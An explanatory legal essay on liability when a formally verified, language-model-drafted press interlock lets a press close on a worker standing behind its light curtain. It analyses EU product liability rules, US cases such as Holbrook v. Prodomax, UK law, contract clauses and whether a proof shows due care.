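An interlock can meet every rule that applies before sale and still injure someone. Who pays depends on where the error was, whether the law treats the program as a product, and what the firms agreed in their contracts. No court appears to have ruled on an injury caused by formally verified control logic, whether written by a person or an AI, so the likely answers come from general legal rules and cases about ordinary machines.

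### A press that passes every check

Suppose a machine builder sells a large press with a light curtain in front of it. The gap between the light beams and the tool is 80 centimetres, enough for a person to stand in. The requirement reads: "The press must not close while anyone is in the guarded area." The builder hires an integrator, whose engineer has a language model write the interlock:

```
Close := Cycle AND CurtainClear;
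```

Cycle is the automatic request for the next stroke, and CurtainClear is TRUE while nothing blocks the light curtain's beams. The language model also drafts the properties, including "Close is never TRUE while CurtainClear is FALSE". The engineer approves them, and a model checker proves that the logic satisfies them all. During the factory acceptance test, a tester holds a rod in the beams, and the press stops.

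Months later, a worker steps through the light curtain with a steel bar to free a jammed part, and the press stops. Once she is behind the beams, CurtainClear turns TRUE again, and the next automatic request closes the press. The press crushes her hand and her phone, and the bar cracks its frame.

The property misread the sensor. CurtainClear means that nothing is in the beams, not that nobody is in the guarded area. (GPT-5.5 misread a sensor in a similar way in MAT-E02.) The usual remedy is a reset button outside the guarded area, in a place from which the whole area is visible:

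```
Ready := (Ready OR Reset) AND CurtainClear;
Close := Cycle AND Ready;
```

An interruption now sets Ready to FALSE, and Ready stays FALSE until someone presses Reset. If the engineer had also checked that the press never closes between an interruption and a reset, the check would have found a two-scan counterexample in the original program.

### Who controlled the error

Seven firms were involved. The AI provider supplied the language model, the verification-tool maker supplied the model checker, and the PLC maker supplied the controller and its compiler. The integrator produced and checked the program. The machine builder wrote the requirement and sold the press under its own name. The owner bought the press, and the employer, a subsidiary of the owner, runs the factory.

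Here the error arose when the requirement became a property. The worker could have suffered the same injury because of an error in four other places:

| Place | Possible error | Who controlled it | Who could have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | It covers only people who reach through the beams | Machine builder | Integrator, or the owner's safety engineers |
| Translation into a property | It treats CurtainClear as meaning that the area is empty | Integrator | A second engineer who knows the light curtain |
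| Checker | It reports a proof although the property is false | Verification-tool maker | Integrator, by running a second tool |
| Plant assumption | The press is supposed to stop within 400 milliseconds, but a worn brake takes 700 | Builder for the original figure, employer for the brake | A technician who measures the stopping time |
| Installed code | The controller runs an older version than the verified one | Integrator at delivery, employer after later changes | Anyone who compares the two versions |

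The brake example shows how an assumption can fail long after delivery. Safety engineers often assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. If the press stops in 400 milliseconds, that person covers 64 centimetres, which is less than the distance from the beams to the tool. If it takes 700 milliseconds, the person covers 112 centimetres and reaches the tool before the press stops. The proof was sound at delivery, and only the employer's maintenance staff could have kept it sound.

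The AI provider did not have sole control over any of the five places. Its model drafted the faulty property, but the integrator decided to use the draft and approved it. The mistake was easy to overlook because the sentence sounds right to anyone who doesn't think about where a person can stand. Splitting the roles, as at GSI, would have given someone else a chance to notice it.

### The worker's claim in the EU

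The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the product liability rules of 1985 for products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed this date from 9 December.) An injured person must show that a defective product caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The press, the PLC and the interlock program are therefore all products. If an integrator sells a new program in 2027 for a press built in 2010, the new rules should apply to the program even though they don't apply to the press.

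A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, which, according to the EU directive's preamble, includes the behaviour of a machine user who loses concentration. They must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as an interlock, failed to do so. A press that closes on someone behind its light curtain is therefore probably defective. Proof that its program satisfies a list of properties makes little difference, because the public expects the press to be safe, and a program that satisfies those properties may still be unsafe.

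The worker could claim from the machine builder, which is liable for the whole press, including defective components made by others. She could also claim from the integrator, which made the defective component. Each can be liable for the full amount, and whichever pays can try to recover part of it from the other.

A claim against the AI provider would be harder. The preamble treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, so the assistant is a product. But it also excludes "the mere source code of software" as information. The provider could argue that it delivered only text, which the integrator turned into a working interlock. The worker could reply that the assistant is a running program and was defective because it wrote dangerous logic. This reply seems stronger for an assistant sold for writing PLC code than for a general chatbot, because buyers can expect more of it. Courts have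 not yet settled this.

The model checker gave a correct verdict on the property it received, so it was not defective. If it had reported a false proof, a commercial supplier could be liable. But the directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a worker might have no claim against the makers of such a checker. The PLC maker is in a similar position to the maker of a working checker, because the controller ran the program as written.

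The employer is not a manufacturer in this scenario, but it would be if its own maintenance engineer had written the interlock with an AI assistant, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A factory that has always bought its control programs could become a manufacturer this way without noticing. National accident insurance may still protect the factory from its workers' claims. In Germany, for example, statutory insurance pays for most accidents at work, and workers usually cannot sue their employer over them.

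### Evidence and presumptions

The worker has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which would be difficult without the integrator's files. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets and require a defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form.

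For the press, the most useful evidence would be:

- the installed program and the version that the integrator verified
- the list of properties and the assumptions behind them
- every result from the model checker, including inconclusive ones
- the instructions to the language model and its first drafts
- the names of the people who approved the properties

If a defendant does not hand over relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the worker shows that the press did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. The Machinery Regulation's requirement that logic errors must not lead to hazardous situations could qualify. The regulation also requires control systems to record new versions of safety software, so a missing record might help her too.

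A third route is an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use. The worker would argue that a press that closes on a person has obviously malfunctioned. The builder could answer that nothing malfunctioned, since the sensor, the controller and the program all worked as designed. The worker's argument seems better, because the preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, a case where nobody needs to find the technical cause. Still, the builder has a better argument when the logic was verified but wrong than when a relay broke.

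Courts must also relax the standard of proof if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult for the worker to prove and she shows that a defect, or its connection to the injury, is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a possible source of such complexity. This rule may matter less here because the fault lies in one line of fixed code that any PLC engineer can read. It would help more in a claim that the language model itself was defective, where the worker would otherwise have to explain why the model misread the sensor.

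Defendants can rebut any of these presumptions. The integrator could use its proof to show that the line order in the program was correct, but this would not rebut the presumption that the press was unsafe.

### Defences

Under the defence most relevant to verification, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. According to the European Union, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the manufacturer actually knew.

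The integrator would almost certainly fail this test, because safety engineers have known for decades that people can stand behind a light curtain. Formal methods also make the defence harder to use. If a model checker would have found the fault with one more property, the fault was discoverable, even though the language model and the integrator's own engineer both missed it.

Some other defences depend on where the error was. A component maker is not liable if the defect came from the finished product's design or from the product maker's instructions. If the builder had told the integrator in writing that CurtainClear means "nobody is in the guarded area", the integrator might escape liability and leave the builder to pay. In the scenario, the builder's requirement was correct and the integrator's property was not, so this defence fails.

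Manufacturers can also use the defence that the defect arose after the sale, unless it comes from software still under their control, including updates. A builder that can still update the press remotely therefore stays responsible for longer than one that keeps no control after handing over the program. If the employer changed the interlock without the builder's consent, the builder could use this defence, and the employer might count as the manufacturer of a substantially modified press.

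The builder also cannot escape liability just by following a safety standard. Under the directive, compliance protects a manufacturer only if complying with the law caused the defect. No law requires a press to restart automatically behind a light curtain, so this defence would not cover that behaviour.

The court can reduce the worker's compensation if she was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a clear instruction to lock the press off. But a mistake by a third party, such as her employer, does not reduce the manufacturers' liability to her.

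Time limits could matter more for control programs than for most products. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. In most cases the right to compensation ends ten years after the product came onto the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Control programs can run for much longer than ten years, so someone hurt in year 15 would have no claim under the directive unless a substantial modification had restarted the ten-year period.

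### The damage to the press

The directive compensates people, not companies, and excludes much of the loss in a typical factory accident:

| Loss | Covered | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes | It is a personal injury |
| Her lost income | Yes | It follows from the injury |
| Her phone, which she also uses privately | Yes | She does not use it exclusively for work |
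| The employer's steel bar | No | It is used exclusively for professional purposes |
| The cracked press | No | It is the defective product itself, and is also professional property |
| Lost production | No | It is a company's economic loss |

The owner would have to rely on its contract with the builder or on national negligence rules. Its claim would therefore depend on what the builder promised and perhaps on whether somebody was careless, and the proof could be important evidence on both questions. The worker's claim from the same accident depends instead on whether the press was safe.

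### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A directive binds the member states, which have to write it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's late-summer update, reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished doing so. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress.

Germany's parliament later passed the new law in the week of 8 October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December, five days before the deadline, that Austria's government had yet to bring a bill before parliament.

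In a country that misses the deadline, a worker normally can't rely directly on the directive in a claim against a private company. The court would apply the existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive where it can. This could leave it uncertain whether the interlock program counts as a product. A claim about the press as a whole should be simpler, because a press is a product under the old rules too.

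National laws also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland does not allow the state-of-knowledge defence, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier for an injured person to benefit from the rule on excessive difficulties. The directive doesn't clearly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether such differences are lawful.

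In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault and give people harmed by AI more help with evidence. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* says the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

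Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. For the press, the withdrawal matters less than one might expect, because the worker can use the product liability rules and a fixed interlock is probably not an AI system anyway. A revived law might help with a claim against the AI provider.

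### A death on a robot line in Michigan

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Under strict liability, an injured person has to show that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. When the alleged defect is in the design, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The corrected press program, with its reset button, would be a cheap alternative. In a negligence claim, the worker has to show that a firm did not take reasonable care.

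The closest case to the press scenario is *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd* (2021), from the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan. Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at a trailer hitch factory where robots worked in neighbouring zones with retractable walls between them. When someone opened a zone's door, the PLC stopped the robots in that zone and raised its walls, but the other zones kept running.

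On 7 July 2015, a robot got stuck across a lowered wall. Holbrook apparently entered one zone by its door and then climbed over the wall into the next. Because she had not opened the second zone's door, the PLC did not stop the robots there or keep others out. After she moved the stuck robot, sensors apparently registered an occupied fixture as empty, which could happen if the part in it shifted by only four millimetres. A robot from a third zone then brought a new part and crushed her head.

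The robots seem to have followed their program. A property such as "a robot brings a new part only if the sensors report an empty fixture" would have held throughout, just as the light-curtain property did for the press. Within hours of the accident, engineers reprogrammed the line so that opening any one door would stop all the zones involved. Her husband argued that the program should have worked this way from the start. (US federal courts generally don't allow such later changes as proof that the earlier design was defective, but they can allow them to show that a safer design was feasible if the maker disputes this.)

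The court held that the PLC program was a product or a component of one, because the assembly line could not work without it, and that it was in any case part of the line's design. This helped the defendants, because it meant the husband could not bring a separate negligence claim. He had argued that the program was not a product, partly to avoid a limit on damages in Michigan's product liability law. So treating software as a product does not always help the injured person.

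Prodomax, the integrator, argued that the product liability claims against it should fail because Holbrook did not follow her employer's safety procedures. The court refused to dismiss the claims for that reason and let them proceed, but it did not decide whether Prodomax was liable.

Other courts may not follow *Holbrook*. *Software Liability* (2022), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, notes that US courts had largely found software not to be a product and that *Holbrook* might be an outlier. Alexander, who writes for a blog on drug and device law, believed it was the first decision to treat software as a product under state product liability law. Still, *Holbrook*'s reasoning fits PLC programs well, because a control program does nothing useful without its machine. A court would find it easier to treat the press and its interlock as one product than to decide the status of software in general.

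It is less settled whether product liability law covers an AI assistant. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot, but only for defects in the app itself and not for the ideas it expressed. A court could treat a faulty interlock written by an assistant as either one. Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. It would matter mainly for claims against the AI provider, since the worker can already sue the builder over the press.

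### Component makers and employers

A PLC maker would probably rely on the component-parts doctrine, which protects firms that sell sound parts to the maker of a dangerous machine. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted this doctrine in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), after another accident with a light curtain. Komatsu had supplied presses for a line that made microwave ovens, and each press had a curtain. On the last press, the robot that removed finished parts stood in the beams, so the line could run only with that curtain off. A worker reached between the inactive posts to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed the worker's hand.

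Under the doctrine, the seller of a component is liable if the component is itself defective and causes the harm, or if the seller substantially participates in integrating it into the design of the larger product and that integration makes the product defective. Building a component to a buyer's specification is not enough to count as substantial participation, and neither is technical advice alone. Otherwise, a supplier would have to hire experts to inspect every machine its customers build.

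A PLC maker that sells a standard controller is therefore fairly safe. Its position is weaker if its AI agent also reads the project, chooses the function blocks and writes the interlock. The firm could call this technical advice, but the agent is designing part of a particular press, and the rule's example of substantial participation is a supplier that helps design a component for a specific product. Nobody knows how a court would decide, since the doctrine dates from a time when only people gave such help. It is even less clear whether a general-purpose language model counts as a component, because no part of it ends up in the press.

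Workers' compensation usually protects the employer. It pays an injured worker regardless of fault, and in exchange the worker generally can't sue the employer for negligence. This gives workers a strong reason to sue the firms that built and programmed the machine. In the Michigan case, the husband sued five companies but not the employer, which paid a $7,000 fine for a safety violation, according to Food Manufacturing. The parts company that had ordered the line left the case because it was neither a manufacturer nor a seller. Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* records that a robot maker had already left in 2019, when the judge found that none of its machines were involved. By September 2021, the integrator was the only remaining defendant.

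Most US states do not allow product liability or negligence claims for damage that a product does only to itself, so the owner's claim for the cracked press frame would again depend on the contract.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the old EU rules. The Act does not mention software, so the worker would do better to claim that the press was defective than that the program was. Northern Ireland also has to adopt the new directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so the same press could soon fall under different rules in Belfast and Birmingham.

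An injured British worker may not need to rely on product liability. Under the Employers' Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, if a third party's fault makes work equipment defective and the defect injures an employee, the law treats the employer as negligent too. The worker could claim from her employer, which must carry insurance for this, and leave the employer or its insurer to pursue the integrator. She would still have to show that someone was at fault, so the quality of the verification could be at issue.

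### What contracts can change

Contracts mainly determine how the firms divide the cost among themselves. Under the EU directive, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes the injured person. But the owner's claim for the press depends almost entirely on the contract's wording.

Suppose the acceptance clause reads "The program shall satisfy the 20 properties in Annex A." The integrator's program satisfies them, so the integrator has kept its promise, and the builder may have no claim for the faulty interlock. If the contract instead requires that the press "shall not close while anyone is in the guarded area", the integrator has breached it. The first clause is easier to test, so both sides may prefer it when they sign. A sensible contract would require the properties as a minimum and also keep the general promise of safety.

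Signing an acceptance certificate can also shift risk, because it often starts the warranty period and makes it harder to complain later about faults that the test should have revealed. The agreed test of the press, in which somebody held a rod in the beams, did not reveal the fault. A test in which someone stood behind the curtain, with the press disabled, would have revealed it. If the owner designed the test, the builder could use this gap against the owner.

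Many contracts also limit the amount that a supplier has to pay. Imagine that the integrator's work cost €60,000, that repairing the press costs €300,000, and that two weeks of lost production cost another €200,000. If the contract limits liability to the price and excludes lost production, the integrator pays at most:

```
60,000 / (300,000 + 200,000) = 12%
```

The builder or the owner bears the rest, depending on their contract. An indemnity, a promise to cover another firm's losses, can shift the cost to another firm, but it is worth little if the firm that gave it has neither money nor insurance.

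The AI provider is usually better protected. Standard terms for AI services commonly warn that outputs may be wrong, make the customer responsible for checking them, and limit the provider's liability, often to about a year's fees. If the integrator pays €6,000 a year for its assistant, it could recover at most about one percent of the €500,000 loss under such a limit. The integrator therefore carries most of the risk of the model's mistakes, although it can't inspect the model and may not be told when a new version replaces it.

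These terms do not bind the worker, who never agreed to them. A warning also can't make a defective product safe, according to the directive's preamble. A disclaimer may still affect what buyers can reasonably expect of an assistant, so it could matter in deciding whether the assistant was defective.

If a small firm supplies a program that becomes part of a machine, EU law also lets the builder agree in the contract not to recover compensation from that firm. Many integrators are small enough to ask for this. A builder that agrees then pays for the integrator's mistakes, so it has a good reason to examine the properties itself.

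Insurance may not cover every gap. Reed Smith advises firms to compare their insurance policies with the new rules, including the rules on software. An insurer that excludes losses from generative AI could argue that the exclusion applies to the press injury because a language model wrote the interlock. The firm would answer that an ordinary control program caused the injury. Asking the insurer in writing before an accident would be much cheaper than settling the question afterwards.

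### Whether a proof shows due care

In a negligence case, the integrator would present its proof as evidence of care, which is a reasonable argument. Few of its competitors use model checking, and IEC 61508 only recommends it at the safety levels that most machines need. The proof also ruled out a class of errors that testing often misses, such as lines in the wrong order. If courts gave no credit for this, firms would have less reason to pay for formal checks.

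The worker's lawyer would use the same documents against the integrator. The list of properties shows what the integrator considered before delivery, and none of the properties concerns a person behind the light curtain. The list also shows that the engineer took CurtainClear to mean an empty area. If the model checker had returned inconclusive results and nobody followed them up, the lawyer would ask why. A dismissed counterexample would be more damaging. If the one that CERN's experts dismissed had led to an injury, the lawyer would have shown the court any record of that decision first.

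US courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Under a formula from Judge Learned Hand, a firm is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability P of the harm times its size L:

```
B < P × L
```

Suppose it takes two hours and €200 to write and check the missing property, the chance of an injury over the life of the press is 1 in 500, and the injury would cost €500,000. The expected loss, P × L, is then €1,000, five times the cost of the precaution. A firm that already owns a model checker can add a property cheaply, so it may find it harder to justify leaving one out than a firm without the tool.

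The second firm is not necessarily safer without the tool, because following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few other owners carried them. If AI makes formal checking cheap and common, courts may one day hold firms liable for not using it.

On balance, a proof is good evidence of care over the property it covers, but weak evidence of care over anything else. Its value in court should also depend on who wrote that property: the proof would be more convincing if it was an engineer who knew the light curtain and worked separately from the programmer, and less convincing if a language model wrote both the program and the property. The worker could also cite voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners, which advises against letting language models make safety decisions. A court can consider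 that guidance when deciding what a careful firm would have done.

The proof may help more in deciding which firm pays than in deciding whether the worker is compensated. Under the EU directive, the builder and the integrator are liable to her even if both were careful. When they argue over their shares of the liability, an expert can rerun the proof to show that the program satisfied its property. The fault could then lie in the requirement, the property itself, the plant assumptions or the installed version, and comparing versions can quickly rule out the last.

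This works only if the integrator kept the program, the properties, the assumptions and the tool versions together. Without these records, it could not show that the builder's requirement was wrong or that the employer changed the code after delivery, and it might have to pay for another firm's error. Some firms might prefer to keep fewer records to limit what a court can order them to disclose, but they would be taking this risk.
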